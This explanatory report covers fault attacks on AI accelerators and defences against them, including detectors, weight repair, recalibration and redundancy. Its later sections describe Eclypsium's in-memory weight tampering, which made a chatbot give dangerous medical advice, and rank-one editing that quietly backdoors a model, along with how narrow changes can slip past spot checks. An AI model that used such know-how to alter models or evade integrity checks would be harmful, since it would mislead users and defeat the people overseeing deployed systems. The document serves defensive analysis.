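Suppose an accelerator processes 100,000 images and an attacker causes a wrong answer on 100 of them. With a detection rate of 88.7%, the detector catches about 89 of these. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900 images, which is 4,995 false alarms. Fewer than one in 50 of the 5,084 alarms is real, so someone investigating them would probably soon stop taking them seriously. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Raising the threshold would lower the rate, but the detector would miss more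 attacks. The problem is worse if the 5% applies to each wavelength separately, because three checks could together flag up to 15% of clean images.

The alarms are more useful for detecting a sustained attack. In the SecONN simulation, a fault in a random phase shifter lowered accuracy by four percentage points, or 40 extra wrong answers per thousand images. The detector would catch about 35 of them and also flag about 48 of the other 960 images. That makes 83 alarms per thousand images instead of the usual 50, a count that typically varies by only about seven by chance. An owner who tracked the alarm rate would notice this attack, but could not distinguish an attack on one important image from a false alarm.

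### Has anyone tested a detector against an attacker who knows about it?

None of the experiments above tested an attacker who adapted to the protections. SerIOS was tested against attacks that started at random moments, and Khosla flipped bits at random. Maji and colleagues assumed an attacker who had studied the system thoroughly, but they searched for the chip's most vulnerable spot with the protections off, then switched them on and attacked the same spot. An attacker who knew about the protections would search with them on, looking for a place where a pulse disturbs the multipliers but not the cipher.

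The SecONN simulation included every phase shifter, so its results give some idea of what a better-informed attacker could achieve. Such an attacker would prefer faults the detector tends to miss, so the worst case of 60.3% is a better guide than the average. Even that may be too optimistic, because the simulation allowed only one fault at a time and only three sizes of phase error. None of the studies considered an attack on the detector itself, such as a fault in the circuit that compares the sums.

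Encrypting the weights, as Maji and colleagues do on their chip, seems most likely to withstand an attacker who knows exactly how the check works. Without the secret key, the attacker can't predict what a changed bit will become after decryption. This reasoning applies only to data on its way into the chip, and only while the key stays secret.

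## How can an accelerator recover from a fault or keep working through it?

After an alarm, an accelerator can repeat the computation, reload its weights from a trusted copy, recalibrate its components, move the work to other hardware, or stop. The best choice depends on the fault's lasting effects. Repeating the computation fails if the disturbance is still present, and reloading the weights corrects only damage to the weights.

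| Fault | Response most likely to work | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, such as a clock glitch | Repeat the computation | The attacker disturbs the repeat too |
| Corrupted weights in memory | Reload from a trusted copy | The copy is also wrong, or the same cells flip again |
| Persistent heating | Recalibrate, or move work to a cooler area | The heat changes quickly or exceeds what the controls can offset |
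| Hardware trojan | Move work to a chip of a different design | The new chip contains the same trojan |

### Repeating, reloading and stopping

Repeating only the computations that raise an alarm adds little work. If a detector flags 5% of clean images, as SecONN's appears to, rerunning the flagged images adds about 5% to the work. But matching answers can still be wrong. On a digital chip, differing answers mean that at least one run was wrong, but a corrupted weight usually gives the same wrong answer twice. On a photonic chip, a heated component takes microseconds to cool, so the same fault may affect an immediate repeat.

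Reloading the model repairs the kind of damage seen in the Neural Compute Stick 2 and ROBBIN experiments, but it doesn't stop the attacker from causing the damage again. With Rowhammer, the same weak cells can flip again, so an owner should load the clean weights into a different part of memory. Reloading doesn't help against the trojan by Warnecke and colleagues, which replaces weights as they enter the chip.

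A trojan activated by a trigger in an image will activate again when the chip reruns that image, but it may have no effect on other images. The owner should therefore keep the flagged image and run it on different hardware, though another chip from the same production run may contain the same trojan.

Stopping is safe for a thumbprint reader, which can refuse to unlock, but much less safe for a car that needs its camera to see the road. An accelerator that stopped at every alarm would halt on one in 20 clean images at a 5% false-alarm rate, and an attacker could shut it down at will by triggering alarms. It makes more sense to stop only if repeating the computation and reloading the model don't clear the alarm, and to keep a slower processor with a clean copy ready to take over.

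### Repairing weights without a full reload

Reloading all of a model's weights interrupts service. A language model with 8 billion 8-bit weights takes half a second to reload on a chip that can load 16 gigabytes per second. Several methods instead repair only the weights that seem to be wrong.

*The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes a recovery method for photonic accelerators, which can keep their weights in ordinary digital memory before converting them to light. The accelerator stores a checksum of the top bits of each group of weights. If a checksum stops matching, the accelerator resets every weight in that group to a preset value. For example, if a bit flip turns a weight of −3 into 5, the error is 8. An earlier method resets suspect weights to 0, which leaves an error of 3. Resetting the weight to −2, a typical value for its group, leaves an error of 1.

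Resetting also changes the healthy weights in the group. In one test with 4-bit weights, the earlier method left average accuracy at 70.7%, lower than the 75.9% with no defence.

The method also stores about 0.2% of the weights, chosen from the most sensitive, in unary code. This code represents 4 as four ones followed by zeros, so flipping any one bit changes the value by only 1. An 8-bit weight would need 255 bits in full unary code, so the method uses a shortened version.

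Lu and colleagues simulated attacks with up to 100 chosen bit flips. On CIFAR-10, the attacks reduced an 8-bit classifier's average accuracy from 88.0% to 32.9%, while the protected version kept 86.7% and used 2.4% more memory. On the harder CIFAR-100, the defence raised average accuracy under attack from 9.9% to 58.1%, compared with 60.2% without an attack. The attacks flipped bits only in the weights, so these results don't cover damage to the checksums or the stored reset values.

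Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, look for unusual activations instead. Counters on the chip record statistics for each layer, such as the share of activations that are zero, and a small classifier decides whether the model has changed. The system then finds the layer whose activations have shifted most and repairs the weights with an extreme z-score,

z = (w − μ) / σ

where w is the weight, and μ and σ are the normal mean and standard deviation of the layer's weights. In an invented layer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a flip that turns 0.01 into 655 gives a z-score of nearly 33,000. A change from 0.01 to −0.03 gives only −1.5, which looks normal. The repair also moves a bad weight towards the layer's usual range without recovering its exact value.

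This may explain why Rahaman and colleagues report near-normal accuracy after repair for image classifiers but only partial recovery for language models. They estimate that the monitoring adds less than 4% to the chip's area, less than 3% to its energy use and 6 to 10% to the time per answer, regardless of how many bits an attacker flips.

An error-correcting code can restore corrupted weights exactly. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) hides the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers, so the code needs no extra memory. A secret key determines which weights share a block, so an attacker cannot easily concentrate flips in one block. In one test, 500 chosen bit flips reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 10.1%, and correction restored it to 94.9%. In another, an attack lowered the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 70.0% to 37.0% on a general-knowledge test,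 and correction restored the full score.

Rahaman and colleagues also report that accuracy stays within about one percentage point of normal when up to 12% of bits flip. This result assumes that the layers holding the check bits stay undamaged, but random faults could hit those layers too. Their stronger code uses 88 check bits for every 48 data bits and can correct 12 flips. At a 12% error rate, about six of the 48 data bits are wrong, which the code can correct. If the check bits had the same error rate, about 16 of the 136 bits would be wrong and correction would usually fail.

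The circuit that checks weights as they load adds only 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator. This figure seems to cover detecting flipped bits but not correcting them, which probably takes more area.

*BitFlipScope* (2025) describes LM-Fix, a method for language models that locates the corrupted rows and columns of a weight matrix and calculates the original weights from stored redundant data. In the simplest case, if a row's weights should add up to 20 and the undamaged ones add up to 15, the damaged weight must have been 5.

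### How DOCTOR recalibrates a photonic chip

These repairs don't help when the stored weights are correct but heat changes the values that the optical components represent. *DOCTOR* (Lu, Banerjee and Gu, 2024) simulates a way to correct such errors on a microring accelerator without retraining the network.

The simulated chip has 16 cores, each an 8-by-8 grid of rings with its own temperature sensors. A controller starts a correction if the average temperature has drifted by more than 0.01 °C since the last correction. Otherwise, it sends test light through the cores to measure the weights they actually apply, and starts a correction if the total error exceeds 5% of the total size of the intended weights.

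The controller first checks whether to move work between tiles, each of which is a row of four cores. It estimates the harm from placing each group of weights on each tile and finds the assignment with the lowest total. In an invented example, a sensitive group has an estimated harm of 8 on a noisy tile and 2 on a quiet one, while a less sensitive group has 3 and 1. Putting the sensitive group on the noisy tile gives a total of 8 + 1 = 9, and swapping the groups gives 2 + 3 = 5. The controller moves all of a tile's weights together because all the cores in a column receive the same input.

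The controller then adjusts the weights. If a ring should apply a weight of 0.70 but measures 0.64, the controller raises its setting slightly, measures again and repeats until the error is small enough. Each round covers only about a fifth of the weight blocks, favouring those where an error would affect the answers most. The process needs no training images. In one simulation, a classifier's accuracy had fallen from 90.9% to 57%, and ten rounds of full adjustment brought it back above 90% in the time of about five inferences.

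The table gives average accuracy over eight combinations of noise and temperature change.

| Network and images | Normal | No correction | On-chip training | DOCTOR | Cycles DOCTOR adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, Fashion-MNIST | 92.78% | 61.04% | 69.27% | 91.77% | 0.14% |
| VGG-8, CIFAR-10 | 90.94% | 49.74% | 57.65% | 90.10% | 3.65% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 73.57% | 13.15% | 24.12% | 71.07% | 5.08% |

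The paper's headline claim is 34% higher accuracy than earlier on-chip training. *Toward Lifelong-Sustainable Electronic-Photonic AI Systems via Extreme Efficiency, Reconfigurability, and Robustness* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) repeats this figure. The 34% refers to percentage points, since the gains in the table are 22.5, 32.5 and 47.0 points, which average 34. The relative improvement in average accuracy is about 67%.

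The comparison somewhat favours DOCTOR because on-chip training, which adjusts the weights using labelled images, made only a single pass through a tenth of the training set. In one ResNet-18 test, accuracy with on-chip training collapsed to 1%. On-chip training also added 500 to 600% to the number of cycles, so DOCTOR is clearly the better choice for a device that has to keep working. DOCTOR raised accuracy by 31 to 58 percentage points compared with no correction.

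The overhead stays low because the controller waits between corrections, for at least 200 inferences in most tests. Waiting 1,000 inferences reduced the overhead for VGG-8 to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 86.6%. Calibration could not restore accuracy when Lu and colleagues placed the rings at less than 40% of the default spacing, because thermal crosstalk became too strong.

### What changes when an attacker causes the heat?

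DOCTOR would probably tolerate mild, steady heat from a malicious circuit nearby, because heat affects a ring the same way whatever its source. Half of the simulated scenarios included a hot spot in one corner of the chip, and VGG-8 stayed at about 90% accuracy in all of them.

The simulated temperatures rose by at most 1 °C, but a difference of 5 °C can ruin the multiplication in a dense microring system. Stronger heat is harder to correct because a heater can add heat but can't remove it. If a ring normally needs 3 °C of warming from its heater, switching the heater off cancels at most 3 °C of outside heat. Beyond that, the chip may have to move the work elsewhere or stop.

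A correction is also accurate only at the temperature at which the controller made it. If the chip then cools, the corrected weights are wrong in the opposite direction. This matters little for slow natural drift, but heaters can change a ring's temperature in microseconds, and Lu and colleagues did not test changes that fast.

Averages can also hide a local fault. In a core of 64 weights with an average size of 0.5, an error of 1 in a single weight is only about 3% of the weights' total size, which is below the 5% trigger. A second limit, on the largest single error, would catch it.

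An attacker who controls the heaters or the controller is harder to stop, because DOCTOR relies on those circuits to make corrections. The owner would need a check that doesn't depend on them. SecONN's comparison of output sums might serve as one, since it runs on a digital coprocessor, but Nishida and colleagues designed it to detect attacks and left recovery to other methods. They also simulated it on MZIs, while the DOCTOR simulations used only microrings.

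Owners should log every correction. A system that quietly repairs the effects of an attack may otherwise hide it.

### Training a network to tolerate faults

Designers can also make a network less sensitive to wrong values before deployment, which helps even when a fault goes undetected. *Light-Bound Transformers* (Chen, Najafi and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision transformers, image models that score how relevant each part of an image is to the other parts. Hardware noise can change which part gets the highest score, and the error then spreads through later layers.

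The team measured the noise in banks of microrings and used it to estimate the uncertainty in each score. If the highest score leads a rival by m, and the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of σ, the probability that noise reverses their order is

P = Φ(−m / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of one standard deviation gives a 16% chance of reversal, and a lead of 1.645 gives 5%. Training penalises leads that are too small and gradually raises the standard from an acceptable 20% chance of reversal to 5%.

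Chen and colleagues report near-normal accuracy in tests that combined real microring measurements with emulation. The method needs no training on the chip and no extra optical multiplications, but its guarantee applies only to noise like that measured by the team. Suppose the leading output is ahead by 1.645 standard deviations. If heat from an attacker shifted the difference by two standard deviations against it, the chance of a reversal would rise from 5% to 64%.

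Other results also suggest that training against random noise gives limited protection. In the DOCTOR simulations, networks trained with 2% weight errors did slightly worse than ordinary ones in two of the three cases. In *The Unlikely Hero*, noise training raised the 8-bit classifier's average accuracy under bit-flip attack from 32.9% to 55.9%, far below the 86.7% that repair achieved. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) reports that, in a simulated wave-based system, testing only against random noise can hide the weakness.

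Afifi and colleagues report that SafeLight's best defenses against trojans in microring accelerators "effectively recover" the lost accuracy. The largest loss was 80.46%, so restoring nine tenths of it would still leave accuracy about eight points below normal.

### Using several chips or several copies

If a network runs on more than one accelerator, the owner can move sensitive layers away from an unreliable chip. Before deployment, AFarePart injects simulated faults into many possible arrangements of the layers and looks for the best balance of speed, energy use and accuracy. During operation, it searches again if accuracy falls by more than one percentage point.

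Debnath and colleagues found that arrangements that accounted for faults lost up to 9% less accuracy than those that ignored them, when each vulnerable weight bit had a 20% chance of flipping. Fault tolerance improved by up to 27.7%. These tests flipped only low-order bits, so they provide little evidence of how the arrangements would perform under a deliberate attack.

The search is also slow for an emergency because it runs 3,600 evaluations (60 generations of 60 arrangements), each of which includes accuracy tests. The device also needs images with known answers to detect a drop in accuracy. An owner could avoid much of the delay by preparing in advance a fallback arrangement for the loss of each chip.

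Remapping can also help with permanent faults inside a single chip. Yin and colleagues describe ELight, a photonic memory system that assigns rows of weights around worn-out cells. It also reduces the number of writes, so the cells wear out more slowly.

The simplest form of redundancy is to run everything more than once. Two copies can reveal a disagreement but don't show which answer is right, and the second copy doubles the computation. Three copies can take a majority vote. If each copy independently gives a wrong answer 4% of the time, at least two are wrong in about 0.5% of cases:

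3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³ ≈ 0.005

Attacks often break the assumption that redundant runs fail independently. Three runs that read the same corrupted weight can all give the same wrong answer, and a voltage glitch can affect every circuit on a shared supply. Separate chips with separate memory and power are safer, and using chips from different manufacturers also offers some protection against a trojan. For many devices, tripling the hardware costs too much. Recalculating only selected outputs of the last layer, as Ordoñez and Yang suggest, adds less overhead but leaves faults in earlier layers uncorrected.

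### PARDEF

Most of these methods deal with one kind of damage. In *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, Duan, Bai and Yang (2026) propose PARDEF, a defence against three kinds of tampering: flipping a few important bits, making small changes to many weights, and altering whole channels, which are groups of weights that produce one feature map.

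PARDEF first uses a secret key to reorder and rescale the network's channels, which makes the most sensitive ones harder for an attacker to find. These changes don't affect the network's answers. For example, if PARDEF doubles one channel's output, it halves the next layer's weights for that channel. It then stores the weights as 8-bit numbers with an error-correcting code, which can repair some damage when the device loads the model. If the code detects damage it can't repair, PARDEF is designed to abort loading.

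The last part works during inference, when the device runs each image five times with slightly different random noise in the weights and averages the results. If the two most likely classes are close, it runs the image 25 times and takes a vote. A GPU can process these runs together, so the median delay increased by at most about 7% in the main tests. If every image needed 25 runs, each answer would take about four times as long as usual.

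The team tested PARDEF on two image classifiers with three image collections. The strongest attacks accounted for every part of the defence. The table shows the percentage of previously correct images that the model misclassified under each attack. The unprotected models faced a simpler version of the same attack.

| Attack | Unprotected models | Models with PARDEF |
|---|---|---|
| A few chosen bit flips | 71–85% | 42–50% |
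| Small changes to many weights | 20–59% | 10–24% |
| Changes to whole channels | 80–93% | 49–70% |

PARDEF reduced all three kinds of damage, but a model that misclassifies half of the images it previously classified correctly is still unusable for most purposes. The defence also lowered normal accuracy by 1.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

These figures seem to describe a device that loads the model even after detecting damage. In a test with 50 flips, the code repaired 64 to 70% of the affected blocks, detected damage it couldn't repair in 29 to 36%, and decoded up to 0.6% to wrong values without detecting an error. If ten blocks were affected and each had a 30% chance of being beyond repair, the device would find at least one such block about 97% of the time. Aborting the load would then prevent most of the wrong answers, but the owner would need a clean copy of the model to keep the service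 running.

PARDEF is much weaker against Rowhammer and other attacks that change weights after loading, because the code has already been applied by then. One classifier's accuracy fell to 50% with 75 flips before loading and to 27% with the same number after loading. Duan and colleagues consider these later attacks outside PARDEF's scope and recommend ECC memory and hardware that protects the integrity of data in use. PARDEF also needs a secure part of the processor to protect its key. Without one, it loses the benefit of the secret reordering.

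### How the methods compare

The accuracy figures below come from different networks and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Only *Light-Bound Transformers* used measurements from real optical hardware, and those tests included noise but no attacker. The area and energy figures for BARE-AI and SANAI come from circuit designs, not manufactured chips.

| Method | Faults covered | Reported overhead | Accuracy recovered | Evidence |
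|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOCTOR | Drifting heat and phase noise | 0.14–5.08% of cycles | VGG-8: from 50% to 90% | Simulation |
| Weight locking and unary code | Bit flips in a photonic chip's stored weights | Up to 3.03% of memory | 8-bit VGG-8: from 33% to 87% | Simulation |
| BARE-AI | Bit flips in weights | Under 4% area, under 3% energy, 6–10% delay | Near normal for image models, partial for language models | Software tests and circuit design |
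| SANAI | Bit flips in protected layers | 0.41% area for checking | ResNet-18: from 10% to 95% | Software tests and circuit design |
| *Light-Bound Transformers* | Microring noise | No extra optical multiplications | Near normal | Hardware measurements and emulation |
| AFarePart | Flips in low-order bits | Small increase in delay and energy | Up to 9% less accuracy loss | Simulation |
| PARDEF | Tampering before loading | Up to about 7% median delay | Partial; bit flips still affect 42–50% of correct images | Software tests |
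| Three copies with a vote | Independent faults | About three times the computation | Depends on how often copies fail together | Calculation above |

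## How realistic are these attacks on deployed systems?

Researchers have carried out fault attacks on commercial GPUs, FPGAs and an accelerator the size of a USB stick, but there is no well-known case of anyone using such an attack against a real victim. This is based on research papers, vendor notices and security news up to November 2026, not on a systematic search of incident databases or court records, so a less publicised case may exist.

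The lack of known victims is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack may leave little trace. A clock glitch doesn't change the stored weights, and reloading the model erases bit flips caused by Rowhammer. An owner who noticed wrong answers would probably suspect a defective chip. At the rate of silent data corruption that Meta reports, a company with 10,000 accelerators should expect about ten faulty ones without any attack, and an attacked device would be hard to tell apart from them.

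### Few people run the hardware in the heat studies

Most of the thermal attacks concern photonic and resistive-memory accelerators, which are rare outside laboratories. Photonic processors have begun to reach customers, and in July 2025 the German company Q.ANT announced that it had delivered one to the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich. Q.ANT builds its chips from lithium niobate, which designers can tune with an electric field instead of a heater, so attacks that misuse heaters may not work on them. Optical links between chips are much more common in data centres, but they carry data rather than multiply weights.

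Resistive memory (ReRAM) is easier to buy as storage than as an accelerator. Panasonic began mass-producing microcontrollers with ReRAM in 2013, but those chips use it to hold programs and data, and an ordinary processor does the arithmetic.

It is unclear how many photonic or ReRAM accelerators customers were running in 2026. For now, the heat studies are more useful to the chips' designers than to anyone defending a working service. Designers can still change component spacing or add sensors, which an owner can't do later.

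### Changing a model after it has passed its checks

On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a report on an attack that changed a model's weights in memory while the model was in use. This is the most widely reported recent demonstration on commercial AI hardware, but it did not use a physical fault. CNN reported it first (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). According to a Taiwanese news account (何, 2026, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*), the altered model in one test advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately. In another test, changes to the weights raised the model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. Eclypsium says the attack takes under a minute and that users would notice nothing.

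The attacker needs a good deal of access. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of CNN's article, says the attacker must control one of two components that sit beside the main processor: the data processing unit, which handles a server's network and storage traffic, or the management controller, which lets staff run the server remotely. Certain security settings must also be off. An attacker who controls the data processing unit can then read and change code and data in the server's memory.

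Eclypsium's attack is tampering through software, because the hardware works correctly throughout. In a Rowhammer attack, a memory cell loses its charge and returns a value that nobody wrote, whereas here the memory correctly stores the weight that privileged code wrote to it. ECC can't detect the change because the memory calculates new check bits for the new weight. A temperature sensor or glitch detector wouldn't detect it either.

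The demonstration is still relevant to physical faults because both kinds of attack exploit the same gap in checking. NVIDIA offers model signing, which lets a customer confirm that a model came from a trusted publisher and that nobody has altered it. But the signature covers only the file, so if the weights change once they are in memory, checking the file again would not reveal it. Eclypsium's report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls this an "integrity gap".

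An owner can detect altered weights by periodically comparing the weights in memory with a trusted record. This is harder than checking a file because loading may convert the weights to another number format or split them among several GPUs, so the record has to match their form after loading. The check also has to run somewhere the attacker doesn't control, since privileged code could return the original values to the checker while the model uses the altered ones. Sending some of the same questions to a clean copy on a separate machine and comparing the answers avoids that problem, but it catches a change only if the change affects one of those answers.

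### NVIDIA's reply

何 reports that an NVIDIA spokesperson said the industry already knew about such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory access protections effectively block this route. Eclypsium's attack requires those protections to be off, so the two accounts are consistent, but NVIDIA and Eclypsium disagree about how often owners leave them off.

There is some reason for concern, because some protections work only if owners turn them on. One is the IOMMU, which NVIDIA advised owners to turn on in its August 2026 notice. Schneier, in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, quotes coverage of two GPU attacks that work only when the IOMMU is disabled, and notes that it is disabled by default in a computer's start-up settings. Some servers will therefore lack this protection. The number is unknown, and neither company's position can be tested without it.

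Eclypsium sells a platform that checks the firmware of GPU servers (the built-in software that runs each component) and looks for counterfeit parts, so it gains if customers worry about both, while NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, gains if they don't. The two companies are also linked: *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Eclypsium, 2026) describes NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration, and Eclypsium had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups the previous December (Eclypsium, 2025). The best independent support comes from two hardware security experts who reviewed the findings at CNN's request and, according to Kalaycı, found them credible. Their judgement supports the claim that the attack works under the stated conditions, but it doesn't show that attackers can easily create those conditions.

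NVIDIA also pointed to a new security platform that monitors AI agents as they work, probably the Open Agent Safety Platform it published on 28 September 2026. This monitoring should help most when an altered model does something unusual, such as opening files its task doesn't require. Bad medical advice given in a normal tone would be harder to recognise.

### Would an attacker with this much access bother?

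One fair objection is that someone who controls a server has easier ways to cause harm. They could steal customers' data, demand a ransom or switch the machine off. If they wanted wrong answers, they could edit the operator's instructions to the model or change its replies before they are sent. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the host machine is the easiest target among the many components that control a running model.

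The objection is stronger still against physical faults. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, describe a malicious software module that rewrites a model's weights in GPU memory, using a technique called rank-one model editing. They work for Stealthium, a company that sells a tool for detecting such changes. The technique replaces a weight matrix W with

W + uvᵀ

where u and v are columns of numbers. For an input x, the layer's output changes by u multiplied by the single number vᵀx. That number is large for inputs related to the edited subject and close to zero for most others, so the model behaves normally on nearly everything else. Flipping bits in the weights is a clumsier way to edit a model, because the attacker has to work with whichever memory cells happen to be weak. Rowhammer can also lead to full control of the host, as it did in GPUThor, but an attacker who gets that far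 can often change the weights through software instead. An attacker who can already write to GPU memory has no reason to hammer it.

The usual reply is that a quiet change to a model's answers may go unnoticed, whereas a crash or a ransom note would not. This is persuasive for some goals. A government might use a slightly biased chatbot to influence another government's analysts, but a criminal who wants money would have little use for one. Eclypsium names China, Russia and the United States among the states that could mount targeted attacks. Its report also raises the possibility that an attack could make a coding assistant choose an unsafe software library or write weaker checks on security certificates. Reloading the model would restore its weights but would not repair the code it had already written.

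Simple spot checks would probably miss a narrow change. Suppose it affects one conversation in 500. If a reviewer reads 50 random conversations, the chance that at least one is affected is

1 − (499/500)⁵⁰ ≈ 10%

The reviewer would need to read about 1,500 to have a 95% chance. It would be more efficient to ask the model a list of high-stakes questions every day, including what to do about chest pain, and compare the answers with those from a clean copy. An attacker who knew the list could avoid it, so the owner should keep it private and vary it.

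Physical faults often cause noticeable failures, which makes an attack harder to hide. On the Neural Compute Stick 2, pulses hung the device almost as often as they made accuracy collapse. If the same rates held for repeated attempts, an attacker would have about a 45% chance of hanging the device before the first collapse. With ECC on, GPUThor caused far more uncorrectable errors than silent ones. Either attack would stay secret only if the owner ignored the crashes.

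Physical faults make more sense for an attacker who lacks privileges, because a fault may be their only way to tamper with the model. For example, a customer on a shared GPU can't write to another customer's memory, and a person standing next to a locked camera can't log in to it.

### Three kinds of exposure

| System | What the attacker needs | Strongest physical evidence | Published precautions |
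|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud GPU | Permission to run a program on the card | Bit flips on four models of workstation GPU | Don't share cards with untrusted customers; keep ECC and the IOMMU on; monitor memory errors |
| Device in a public place | A few minutes close to the device, and practice on an identical one | Collapse of accuracy on one commercial accelerator | Test inputs with known answers; encrypted weights; fault sensors; regular reloading |
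| Chip from an untrusted supplier | A dishonest vendor, factory or reseller | A trojan running on an FPGA | Compare outputs with trusted software; keep a chip of a different design in reserve |

The shared cloud GPU is the most realistic target for a fault attack today because it is widely used and the attacker doesn't need physical access to it. It is also the easiest of the three to protect, since a customer can pay for a card that nobody else uses. A dedicated card doesn't remove the risk completely, because untrusted code on a single customer's machine can mount the same attack, according to The Hacker News. A company that lets outsiders run programs on its own GPUs therefore needs the same precautions.

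A cloud customer also has to consider the people who run the machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps a customer's data encrypted or otherwise protected while in use. The platform's operator should never see unencrypted weights, their decryption keys or decrypted memory. Before a key service releases the keys, the server must provide cryptographic evidence of what hardware and software it is running, a step called attestation. These protections should make Eclypsium's route through a compromised management controller much harder, because the controller would be outside the protected area.

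Confidential computing is less reliable against someone who can open the server. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports vulnerabilities in this type of protection, which NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all sell. Another attack, DDRop, uses a device that costs under $200 to build and sits between the processor and a memory module. According to The Hacker News, it defeats Intel's and AMD's versions, which encrypt memory but do not guarantee that a read returns the latest data rather than an older copy (a property called "freshness"). A technician in the data centre could install such a device, but a remote customer couldn't.

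An attacker who can reach a device in a public place often has simpler options, such as covering a roadside camera's lens or stealing the camera. A fault attack is worth the effort only if the device has to keep running and appear to work normally. The persistent collapses on the Neural Compute Stick 2 are fairly easy to catch because they last until someone reloads the model. Even an hourly test on a few images with known answers would reveal one. A glitch timed to spoil a single image would escape that test, and detecting it requires sensors or checks on every computation, which use energy and chip area. That overhead is easier to justify for a device that unlocks a door than for one that counts cars.

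Evidence about untrusted suppliers is the thinnest. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) warns of counterfeit chips entering global distribution channels. Counterfeiters usually want to sell a cheap part at a high price, so a fake chip is more likely to be unreliable than to contain a trojan. A closer parallel is a report from October 2026 about a cryptocurrency wallet made by Trezor. A customer in Indonesia said that the wallet, which he had bought from a reseller, contained an extra circuit board that sent out its secret recovery phrase over a mobile network. The Hacker News notes that Trezor had not yet examined the device when it warned other buyers. If the report is accurate, someone found it worthwhile to tamper with hardware for an immediate reward. A trojan in an accelerator would take more skill and bring a less direct reward, so a government is more likely to use one than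 a thief is.

Attestation can show that a chip holds the manufacturer's key and runs the expected firmware, which should expose many counterfeits. It would not detect a trojan that a dishonest vendor or factory added to the circuit, because the chip would still hold a genuine key. The buyer would still need to compare the chip's outputs with those of trusted software.
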